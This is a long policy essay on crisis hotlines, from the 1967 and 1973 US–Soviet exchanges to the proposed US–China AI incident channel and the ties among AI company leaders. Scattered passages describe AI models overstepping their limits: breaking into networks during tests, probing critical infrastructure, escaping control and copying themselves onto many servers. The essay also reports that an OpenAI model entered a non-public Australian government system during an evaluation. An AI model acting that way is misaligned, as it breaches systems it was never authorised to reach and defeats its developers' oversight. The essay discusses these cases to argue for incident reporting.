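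Kosygin answered five minutes after the Americans sent this message, if the logged times are right. He wrote that he was in constant contact with Damascus and that Israel was still advancing on the city. Written messages allowed the leaders time to think before replying, but did not require them to take it.

Neither leader could establish the facts over the hotline. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to find friendly governments that still had diplomats in Damascus. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that the ceasefire report "had better be" correct, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. Having reassured Moscow, Washington had another reason to make sure Israel stopped fighting. Some of the most useful news came from television, which showed the Security Council live as members heard that Israel had accepted the UN's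 ceasefire arrangements.

While Johnson was out of the room, McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet toward the eastern Mediterranean. Soviet submarines were following the fleet, and Helms expected them to report the turn to Moscow at once, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson came back and agreed. His hotline messages to Kosygin were polite and did not mention the move, so the military signal reached Moscow through its submarines.

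It is hard to say whether the fleet affected anything. McNamara gave the order by telephone at an unrecorded time, and the written version did not go out until 11:22. Nine minutes later, Kosygin was already writing about the next steps after the fighting. Johnson closed the exchange just before noon, a little over three hours after the threat.

Simon and Simon call the ultimatum reckless and credit the peaceful outcome mainly to level heads in Washington. They also describe a lunch at which a Soviet intelligence officer was supposed to find out informally how the Americans would respond to an intervention, but the lunch took place too late to matter. The hotline was faster than the informal contacts that might have shown each side how serious the other was.

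### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, and the superpowers again sponsored a ceasefire that did not hold. On October 23 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain to President Richard Nixon that Israel was violating the ceasefire, and Nixon replied over the same line.

Brezhnev sent his far more dangerous letter of October 24 through Dobrynin instead of over the hotline. Dobrynin read it by telephone that evening to Henry Kissinger, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Israel had trapped an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops together to enforce the ceasefire, and wrote that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

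Kissinger understood the message, but he and the other senior officials who met that night without Nixon could not tell whether Brezhnev was bluffing. They knew that Soviet airborne divisions were on alert, and they worried that Moscow thought the Watergate scandal had left Nixon too weak to respond. Shortly before midnight, they raised the alert level of US forces around the world, including nuclear forces.

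Washington sent its written reply through the Soviet embassy early the next morning. As in 1967, American officials expected Soviet intelligence to notice the military move without being told. Egypt then dropped its request for a joint American-Soviet force, and the Security Council created a peacekeeping force that excluded American and Soviet troops.

A faster channel would not have removed the reason for the alert, because Brezhnev's threat was clear enough and the uncertainty was about what he would do next. His letter went through Dobrynin, who had a close working relationship with Kissinger, could deliver it at once and could answer questions about it. With this back channel available, the two governments used the hotline for only part of the crisis.

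### India, Afghanistan and an American election

In December 1971 India was defeating Pakistan in what is now Bangladesh. The Soviet Union backed India, and Nixon feared that India would go on to attack West Pakistan. On December 12 he sent Brezhnev a hotline message urging quick action to restrain India, while an American carrier group headed for the Bay of Bengal. Much of the bargaining still went through Soviet diplomats in Washington. The war ended within days, but India may never have intended the wider attack, so it is doubtful that the hotline prevented one.

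President Jimmy Carter used the line on December 28, 1979, to demand that the Soviet Union withdraw the troops it had just sent into Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied, falsely, that the Afghan government had invited them. Soviet forces had just killed the country's leader, and Carter said publicly that Brezhnev had not told the truth. The line worked without technical trouble, but Carter's protest came after Moscow had made its decision, and the troops stayed for nine years.

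On October 31, 2016, President Barack Obama's administration warned Moscow that it would treat interference with the coming presidential election as a grave matter. It sent the warning through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the duty desks that exchange arms control notices. A 2013 agreement had allowed the centers to handle serious cyber incidents too, so Washington could send a formal, written warning without a message from one president to the other. People often describe this warning as another use of the "red phone", though it did not go over the hotline. By then, Russian intelligence had already stolen Democratic Party emails and arranged their publication.

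After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American and Russian militaries set up another line to avoid accidental clashes. That November, an anonymous American official told Reuters that the two sides had used it only once, over Russian operations near Ukrainian infrastructure. The official said they did not use it when a Ukrainian missile landed in Poland, a NATO member, although such a line might help to explain that kind of accident.

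### The alarms of 1983

Two of the most frightening episodes of the later Cold War occurred in the autumn of 1983, and neither is known to have prompted a hotline message. On September 26, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched several nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the system was wrong and reported a false alarm.

The hotline could hardly have helped. Petrov had minutes to decide and no authority to contact Washington. The Americans could have said that they had launched nothing, but they did not know that anyone in the Soviet Union thought they had. Even if Moscow had asked, a denial would have proved little, because an attacker would also have denied launching.

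In November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise to practise the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials suspected it might conceal a real attack, and the Soviet Union put aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how close this came to war. American leaders learned only later how seriously some in Moscow might have taken the exercise, so at the time they saw no reason to send a reassuring message. The Soviets could have asked about the exercise, but a government that fears a surprise attack may not want to reveal what it has noticed.

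An AI company could be in the Americans' position. If one of its models breaks into a rival's network during what its staff believe is a contained test, the rival will see an attack but may not know whom to call, and the company won't call because it doesn't know it has anything to report.

### Did the hotline prevent a war?

Two weeks after the Six-Day War, Johnson told Kosygin that their messages had "managed to alleviate the situation". The documents support a modest version of this claim. Johnson explained a suspicious flight of aircraft, Kosygin passed the explanation to Egypt, and Moscow dropped a false accusation after checking it. On June 10 the two men exchanged six messages in about three hours, whereas a single letter had taken nearly twelve hours in 1962.

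These crises do not show that there would have been a war without the hotline. In 1967, Israel had told the American ambassador that it hoped to stop fighting within hours, and Washington had that report at 2:50 a.m. on June 10, six hours before Kosygin's threat arrived. The fighting might have ended that day anyway. Historians also lack a reliable record of what the Soviet leaders were prepared to do. The Cuban missile crisis, which was more dangerous than any of these, had ended peacefully without a hotline.

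Some critics object that a hotline gives leaders a quick way to threaten or deceive each other. Kosygin did use it to threaten Johnson, but a Soviet diplomat in New York gave the Americans much the same warning on the same day, so the threat did not depend on the line. The hotline did let Johnson answer privately within an hour, before either man had committed himself in public. The objection about deception is harder to dismiss. Brezhnev's explanation in 1979 was false, and sending it over the hotline made it no more credible than an embassy letter would have been.

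A hotline also can't create trust. The Liberty notice impressed the Soviets on June 8, but they threatened war on June 10. Still, Johnson didn't need Kosygin to trust him about the carriers, because Soviet ships could check what he said. A message between enemies can be useful if the recipient can verify something in it. An AI company might similarly send an account name and the time of a login, which the other company can look up in its own records.

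The hardest problem is the one from 1983, when the side that could have offered reassurance did not know there was a crisis. Routine notices address this better than more hotline calls would, because nobody has to recognise a crisis before sending them. Governments can announce missile tests and large exercises in advance through desks such as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. An AI company could likewise tell its rivals in advance how to recognise traffic from its security tests and which desk to call if any of it turned up where it shouldn't.

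## Hotlines between other rival states, and the proposed US–China line for AI incidents

American and Soviet leaders generally got answers to the crisis messages they sent each other over their hotline, though some of the answers were false. China, by contrast, has refused calls from Washington, and North Korea has gone for years without answering calls from Seoul. Officers from India and Pakistan, and from the American and Russian forces in Syria, mostly did answer each other, although relations between their governments were no better.

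### Unanswered calls to Beijing

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged American plane landed at a military airfield on Hainan without permission, and Chinese soldiers detained its crew of 24.

The two presidents had had a direct telephone link since 1998, but it did not speed up the first contact. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific, knew senior Chinese officers, but he and the embassy staff spent hours telephoning officials who neither picked up nor called back. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Joe Biden's White House, complained in 2021 that when Washington had tried its hotline to Beijing, the phone had rung for hours in an empty room.

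The most likely explanation is that Chinese officials did not yet have an agreed position, and nobody wanted to speak to the Americans without one because anything they said might have conceded a point about who caused the collision. The crew went home after 11 days, once Washington gave China a letter saying that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance.

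A line between the two defence ministries followed. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, won China's agreement in principle in November 2007, officials signed the arrangement in February 2008, and Gates made the first call that April. But one side has to request a call and the other has to accept it, so the line suits planned conversations better than urgent warnings.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and Wei Fenghe, the Chinese defense minister. The equipment was working, but China declined the call, and its defense ministry said a few days later that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

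Wei might not have been much use anyway. Austin was asking for the official who shared his title, but a Chinese defence minister does not have the same powers. The minister handles relations with foreign armed forces but does not command troops, who answer to the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping.

China has taken other calls. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, his Chinese counterpart, to say that none was coming, and called again in January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Nobody thought to offer such reassurance during the Able Archer exercise of 1983, and Milley could offer it only because intelligence officers had noticed the fear. When the calls became public, some Republicans accused Milley of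 acting behind the president's back. Milley told a Senate committee that senior defence officials had known about them. It's unclear whether the calls prevented anything.

### Korean lines as political signals

North and South Korea opened their first direct telephone line in September 1971, at the border village of Panmunjom, to arrange talks between their Red Cross societies. They later added military lines and, in April 2018, one between the offices of the two leaders. When relations are good, staff at the liaison office and the military desks make routine calls every morning and afternoon.

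North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering to show displeasure. It cut the Panmunjom line in 1976, after its soldiers killed two American officers there, and again in 2016, when Seoul shut a jointly run industrial park. Before contact resumed in January 2018, officials sometimes passed messages across the border by megaphone. In June 2020 North Korea cut every line because activists in the South were sending propaganda leaflets over the border, and a week later it blew up the two countries' liaison office. It restored the lines in July 2021, stopped answering two weeks later over a US–South Korean military exercise, resumed in October, and stopped again in April 2023. South Korean staff were still making their daily calls two years later.

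The silence contributed to a death in September 2020, when a South Korean fisheries official disappeared from a patrol ship near the disputed sea border. North Korean soldiers found him in the water and shot him dead some hours later. South Korea's military was following events through intelligence but had no working line to ask for his return. South Koreans have argued ever since over whether the government could have used another route. The two leaders had exchanged cordial letters that same month, apparently through their intelligence services, so a route did exist for other purposes.

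North Korea also kept answering a separate telephone at Panmunjom, which connects its army to the United Nations Command, the American-led force that oversees the armistice. In October 2024 it used that phone to announce that it was about to fortify the border, and said it was giving notice to prevent an accidental clash. The North Koreans evidently understood the use of a warning but didn't want to give one to Seoul.

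### The Tuesday call between India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have several hotlines. The most important one during fighting dates from 1971 and links their armies' directors general of military operations. Since the early 1990s, staff officers from the two sides have held a call every Tuesday to complain about firing across the line that divides Kashmir, or to arrange the return of people who have accidentally crossed it.

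India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, drones and aircraft. The fighting began on May 7, when India struck what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, the Indian director, later said that India had tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who brusquely rejected the approach and promised a severe response. The fighting got worse even though the line was working that day.

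At 3:35 p.m. Indian time on May 10, Major General Kashif Abdullah, the Pakistani director, called Ghai. They agreed that both sides would stop firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, and Ghai sent another message over the hotline. The two men spoke again on May 12 to confirm that the ceasefire would continue.

How much credit the line deserves is disputed, because American officials had spent the previous day phoning both governments. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either country did and has claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked Trump, while India insists that the two armies settled the matter directly. The political leaders had probably already decided to stop, and the generals then set the time and gave the order. That role was modest but necessary, since the two armies couldn't stop firing together without an agreed time.

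The line has also gone unused when it could have helped. On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and nobody died. India said nothing publicly for two days, until after Pakistan had announced the intrusion. Pakistani officials complained that India had not used the hotline to warn them, although a missile in flight between two nuclear-armed states is a clear reason for an urgent call. The Indian officers may not have understood at once what had happened, or they may have been waiting for permission to admit it.

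In November 2008, two days after gunmen from Pakistan began an attack on Mumbai, somebody posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, according to the newspaper Dawn, which broke the story. The caller had used an ordinary telephone. A dedicated line would have made the impersonation much harder, provided that Pakistani officials had insisted on using it to verify the call.

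### The line between officers in Syria

When Russia began bombing in Syria on September 30, 2015, American aircraft were already attacking the Islamic State group there. A Russian general gave notice in person at the American embassy in Baghdad and asked the United States to keep its aircraft out of the way. Three weeks later the two countries signed a memorandum on flight safety, which they have never published. It set up a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and the Russian headquarters in Syria. The military calls this deconfliction, which means keeping forces out of each other's way without coordinating what they do.

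Officers used the line every day, often several times. One failure came on September 17, 2016, when aircraft from the American-led coalition bombed Syrian government soldiers near the city of Deir ez-Zor, mistaking them for Islamic State fighters. The Americans had given the Russians an inaccurate location beforehand. After the bombing began, a Russian officer called the line, asked for his usual contact, who was away from his desk, and chose to wait for him. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who investigated for the US military, found that the wait lasted 27 minutes and that the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes in that time. The coalition stopped bombing soon after it received the message.

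In April 2017 the United States used the line to warn Russian officers that it was about to fire cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russians were stationed. Russia announced the next day that it was suspending the memorandum in protest, and resumed it about a month later. It declared another suspension in June, after an American jet shot down a Syrian one, but General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the same day that the officers were still talking. Russia seems to have wanted to protest publicly while still using the line to avoid mid-air collisions.

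The line faced a different kind of test in February 2018, when several hundred fighters advanced on a base near Deir ez-Zor where American troops were stationed. American officers called the Russians before and during the attack, and the Russian command assured them that "it was not their people", as James Mattis, the US defense secretary, told senators. American aircraft and artillery then killed a large number of the fighters. Many of the attackers were Russians working for Wagner, a private military company with close ties to the Kremlin. The Americans could not tell whether the Russian officers had lied or had not known what a Russian company was doing a short distance away.

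### Why some of the calls were answered

The clearest difference is whether answering looked like a concession. China in 2023 and North Korea on many occasions treated conversation as a favour, so refusing it was an easy way to express anger. The Syrian line was harder to use this way, because a call about an aircraft's altitude conceded nothing. In 2025 India publicly stressed that Pakistan's general had placed the call, and presented this as a sign that Pakistan had asked for the fighting to stop. That might make the next Pakistani general slower to call, so governments that want their calls returned would do better not to publicise who called first.

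The rank of the people talking has a similar effect. A conversation between two ministers is a diplomatic event that their staffs have to prepare for and journalists will ask about. Two colonels can talk without anyone noticing, but they may have no power to act on what they hear. The Indian and Pakistani directors are an unusually good compromise, because they can pass orders down their own armies and are still obscure enough to talk every week.

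Routine use also seems to matter, though it guarantees less than its advocates sometimes suggest. A weekly or daily call keeps the equipment working and gives each side a voice to recognise. But the two Koreas had twice-daily calls, which only gave the North something more to cut off. The case of the officer who waited 27 minutes for a familiar colleague also shows that routine can lead people to rely on a particular person instead of whoever is on duty.

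However, lines between officers may have done better largely because the officers had more pressing reasons to talk. American and Russian pilots could have collided at any time, and both air forces wanted to avoid that. By the time Austin's request reached Beijing, the balloon was in the Atlantic. China had little to lose by refusing, and might also have refused a call between colonels.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed about AI

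In principle, both countries would want to hear early about an AI incident, such as a model breaking into foreign computers without its developer's permission. American and Chinese officials discussed the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not create a line for reporting them. The subject came up again at the summit between Trump and Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said there that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

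The proposal for an alert line became public on September 20, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent had met a delegation led by He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Afterwards Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to *US pitches new AI alert system to China* (Viviani, 2026). The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that American officials had kept their restrictions on selling advanced chips to China out of the proposal, and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. At that stage the two sides had agreed only to keep talking about it.

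By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. But the Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American wording, refers to "AI incidents" throughout. The difference matters only if someone later argues that an SI incident has to involve an unusually powerful model.

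Both governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *Urgent* (2026), the first notice from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, covered the agreement on the channel in a single sentence. China's official list of results, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), was one page long and light on details, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the two presidents would make good use of the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

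At the same summit, the two governments promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This may also be relevant to AI, because a malfunctioning autonomous weapon would be a military matter. The governments have not explained how the military arrangement would fit with the AI channel, or which one an officer should use if a drone stopped responding to its operators' commands.

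In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the September agreement would give each government a direct way to warn the other about a serious incident. He also expected the two to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted him as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's public summary did not mention the exchange of testing methods, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

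Trump and Xi met again for an hour on November 19 at a summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and much mutual praise. On AI, Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump had publicly rejected guardrails since before the September summit, even while American officials privately discussed them with the Chinese (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

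There is no public sign so far that the channel is working. The leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

This is not unusually slow, since the Washington–Moscow line took more than eight months to set up. But the published American and Chinese statements contain far less technical detail than the 1963 memorandum, and no comparable duty to deliver messages promptly.

An earlier US–China hotline gives reason for caution about the proposed one. In September 2015, during another state visit, Barack Obama and Xi agreed to set up a hotline for problems that arose when one country asked the other for help with cybercrime. Officials held several rounds of talks, but little was heard of the arrangement afterward. There is little public evidence that anyone used it in a serious emergency.

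### Three arguments for a line

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Founders Pledge, argued for an AI incident hotline in the publication Lawfare in 2024, well before either government had proposed one. Ruhl argues for layered defence, in which safety testing and regulation are meant to prevent accidents, but because these will sometimes fail, governments also need a way to contain the accidents that still happen.

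In one of Ruhl's examples, an American military drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the US military wants to tell China that nobody ordered what the drone is doing. In another, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has trained an advanced model that has begun accumulating money on stock markets and probing systems connected to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington might then have only minutes to act together.

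These examples need quite different lines. The drone case is the old hotline problem of a government explaining the behaviour of its own equipment, and an officer could handle it much as American and Russian officers did in Syria. In the laboratory case, neither government owns the model, neither may be able to switch it off, and a useful call would cover technical details that leaders would not know. Ruhl argues persuasively that a call would be better than no call. It is much more doubtful that the two governments could decide anything in minutes, given how long they have taken to decide on the line.

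Something like the military case may already have occurred. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had come close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East earlier that year, because an AI-generated intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. The intelligence was wrong. Armed personnel were already in the air when somebody caught the error, according to Kahn's (2026) retelling in *Beijing and Washington agree to talk about an AI hotline*. A line could have helped calm things down after a boarding, but it could have helped correct the report beforehand only if the Americans had been willing to ask Beijing what was on the ship and to believe the reply.

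Kahn is more sceptical that a hotline would help if a model escaped its developer's control. If the model attacked banks around the world and copied itself onto servers in many countries, a warning might give the other government time to protect its own banks, but it would not remove the copies. This is a fair objection to expecting a hotline to stop such an incident. It is a weaker objection to the narrower case for warnings, since a bank benefits from disconnecting a vulnerable system an hour earlier.

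On October 7, 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed her own line, a secure channel to Beijing modelled on the Washington–Moscow hotline. The two countries would use it when a major malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident threatened either one's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Before the September summit, she and 16 colleagues had urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on AI with Xi, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

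By then Trump and Xi had already agreed to establish a channel, so the idea was not new. The other measures in Cantwell's plan may be more useful. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for future laws and executive orders, and the plan includes independent audits before release, continuous testing and the reporting of serious failures. Those reports would at least give the government information to pass on to Beijing. But the framework is a proposal, and it does not bind AI developers until Congress or the president acts.

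*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasises practice over hardware. It responded to the announcement of the incident line as the September summit ended. The institute is not neutral, since it also promotes CATALINK, the proposed secure network for leaders. The experience of India and Pakistan supports the essay's general point about habit, but the Korean experience shows its limits. Regular contact makes an answer more likely when both sides want to answer, but it has not stopped a government from refusing to answer as a deliberate signal.

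If the two governments want to make a habit of talking, they will need something to discuss between emergencies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reports. Regular test messages, like those on the Washington–Moscow line, would be a more modest start.

### Reaching the company behind the model

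A government official who answers a hotline call about a missile launch can ask the country's armed forces whether they launched it, and they have to reply. But most of the leading AI models belong to private companies, so the official who answers in Washington may know less about what a model is doing than the Chinese official who is calling.

Suppose a Chinese bank finds an intruder in its payment system at 3 a.m. Washington time. The intruder works very fast and appears to be using servers rented in Virginia. A Chinese official calls the new channel and asks whether this is an American attack. The American duty officer doesn't know. The intruder could be a criminal, an intelligence agency or an AI model that has escaped from a company's test. To find out, the officer has to learn who rented the servers, which may mean waking somebody at a cloud provider, and then reach an engineer at the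 AI company who can read the logs and has the authority to stop the test. Until then, the officer can honestly say only that Washington is looking into it, which won't reassure Beijing because Washington would say the same if it were behind the attack.

This is close to what happened with Wagner in 2018. The Americans reached the Russians by telephone, but the answer they got was worthless because the Russian officers depended on a private company for the facts. An AI company's test is even harder for a government to detect than a column of armed men.

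OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an ally of the United States. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, officials in Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American spies, and officials in Washington could have sincerely denied spying without knowing what had happened.

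So the international line needs a domestic one at each end. The American duty desk would need a current list of people at every frontier developer who can answer at any hour, and it would have to call them regularly because staff change jobs often. The companies would have to be obliged to answer. They would also need to know in advance what the government may repeat to Beijing, since a company that expects its technical secrets to reach a Chinese rival will say as little as it can. The person on duty would need to understand enough about AI to ask for the right log.

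Companies also need a way to send warnings abroad. If an engineer at an American company saw a model enter a Chinese system, they would have to tell someone senior, who would tell the government. The government would then decide whether to inform Beijing, where an official would have to find the right bank or ministry. Anyone in this chain might wait for legal advice. India took two days to publicly explain its accidental missile launch in 2022, even though that involved only one government and its own air force. A direct line between companies could skip several of these steps, though an American developer might hesitate to call a Chinese competitor without asking Washington first.

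The Chinese side would have much the same problem. Beijing has more power over its companies than Washington has over its own, but it would not immediately know what a model was doing, and a manager who fears punishment may delay reporting an incident. Several leading Chinese companies also publish their models for anyone to download. Once someone else runs a copy on their own servers, the company that trained it can neither see what it does nor turn it off.

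The United States and China have no shared criteria for which AI incidents warrant a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to EconoTimes. He worries that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Automated programs constantly probe banks and ministries, so a low reporting threshold would overwhelm the hotline's staff with trivial alerts. A high threshold would tempt each government to decide that its own embarrassing incidents fell just below it. One workable rule might be to report whenever a developer knows that its model has entered a system in the other country without permission, however little damage it has done, because a company can establish this from its own logs.

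Even a prompt and truthful call may not convince the other side, because a government covering up its own hacking would also say that a model had acted on its own. As with Johnson's denial about the carriers in 1967, it helps if the other side can check part of the story, such as the network addresses the model connected from and the minute the company shut it down. The duty officer can get those details only from the company, which is another reason for the officer to have its phone number.

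## Personal relations between the heads of the AI companies

Most of the people who run the leading AI companies know each other. Many have worked together, invested in each other's ventures or tried to hire each other, so one chief executive could in principle warn another of a break-in by text message. But some have also sued or publicly insulted each other, and outsiders cannot easily tell which of them would answer such a message.

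### Colleagues, investors and recruits

Amodei worked at Google before he joined OpenAI in mid-2016. At the time he lived in a group house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI co-founder, often visited because he knew Daniela from an earlier job. These details come from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The Journal's reporters interviewed employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, and left most of them unnamed.

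Hassabis founded DeepMind with Suleyman, who now builds competing models at Microsoft. Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and Google now owns a stake in Anthropic. Such ties give people reasons to talk, but they also cause suspicion. In 2022 Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI investor who sat on its board, helped start a rival, Inflection. That October Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Altman in a private message that he felt betrayed. In his reply, Altman credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when nobody else would, but described him as very motivated by status (TechYes, 2026).

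Much of the best evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026 and ended in a verdict for OpenAI. The three-week trial exposed private texts, emails and Brockman's journal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reported that Musk had offered Altman a seat on Tesla's board as part of an effort to build an AI lab there. Shivon Zilis, a close associate of Musk who also advised OpenAI, included finding a way to recruit Hassabis in a list of possible plans. Court papers also showed that Musk had contacted Zuckerberg in early 2025 about helping to finance a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI, but Zuckerberg did not join the bid.

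Nearly all of this contact concerned jobs, money or control of a company. That may be partly because the lawsuit was about who controlled OpenAI and what its founders had promised each other, so the lawyers had little reason to ask for messages about security. The exhibits show that these people could reach each other when they wanted something, but they are weak evidence of how often these people discussed security.

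Old acquaintances can also lose touch. Sutskever worked with Altman for more than eight years and left in 2024 to start a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman before that.

### Hassabis's good terms

On January 20, 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis told Emily Chang of Bloomberg that he was "on pretty good terms" with the heads of almost all the other leading laboratories. He cited close work with Anthropic on safety and security protocols, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), a summary of the interview. He would have preferred a more formal arrangement, an international research institution modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory. But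 he acknowledged that international cooperation was difficult at the time, and offered cooperation between lab leaders as a fallback.

Hassabis said this on the record, where his rivals could have contradicted him, but the claim is vague. "Almost all" allows for an exception or two, and Anthropic is the only company he is reported to have named. Google's investment in Anthropic also gives the two companies a business reason to get along. Their joint work on security protocols suggests that some of their staff know each other, which may be more useful in an emergency than friendship between the chief executives. It is unclear from the summary what the protocols cover or whether they include an after-hours emergency number.

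Some independent evidence supports the idea that rivals will listen to Hassabis. In July 2026 he proposed a self-regulatory body of AI experts, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026), people at Microsoft and OpenAI encouraged him. The article suggested that living in London had helped him stay out of Silicon Valley's feuds.

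This could make Hassabis a useful go-between for two companies whose leaders aren't speaking. The time difference would help too, because 2 a.m. in San Francisco is normally 10 a.m. in London. However, a company that found a rival's stolen credentials would have to tell Google about the theft, possibly before the rival knew, and the rival might object. The arrangement would also depend on Hassabis being willing and available.

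### The call between OpenAI's board and Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By the end of that weekend, the directors and Anthropic's leaders had discussed a merger that would put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. This is one of the few known cases of a frontier developer's leaders turning to a rival during a crisis, and some of them have described it under oath.

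The fullest sworn account is the deposition of Sutskever, one of the four directors who removed Altman, along with Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a merger proposal. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic joining a call that followed. They were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify. He said the discussions continued "extremely briefly."

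Sutskever also testified that he was very unhappy about the proposal and that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. After the transcript came out, Toner wrote publicly that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' views, the Marketing AI Institute reported.

The sworn evidence doesn't establish whether Toner approached Anthropic or Anthropic approached her, and Sutskever said he did not know. The Information reported at the time that the board had made the approach. Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* says the directors raised a merger as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to replace Altman. That may well be right, but Palazzolo did not say who had told her.

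In video testimony that jurors watched in 2026, Toner called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a short summary of another news story, adds that the call was late at night and that OpenAI's whole executive team was threatening to resign.

The episode is fairly good evidence that personal ties let rival companies reach each other quickly. Their leaders were on a call within about two days, with no agreed procedure. The Amodeis had left OpenAI less than three years earlier, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker co-founded by Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky.

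Those ties later became grounds for suspicion. At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's connection to Karnofsky and about an October 2023 article in which she had praised Anthropic. A director who calls a friend at a rival company may be acting properly and still have to explain the friendship years later. Two of the directors disagree about how the conversation began, and a log of who called, when and why would have helped everyone involved. Historians of the Washington–Moscow hotline can often give the minute at which a message was sent.

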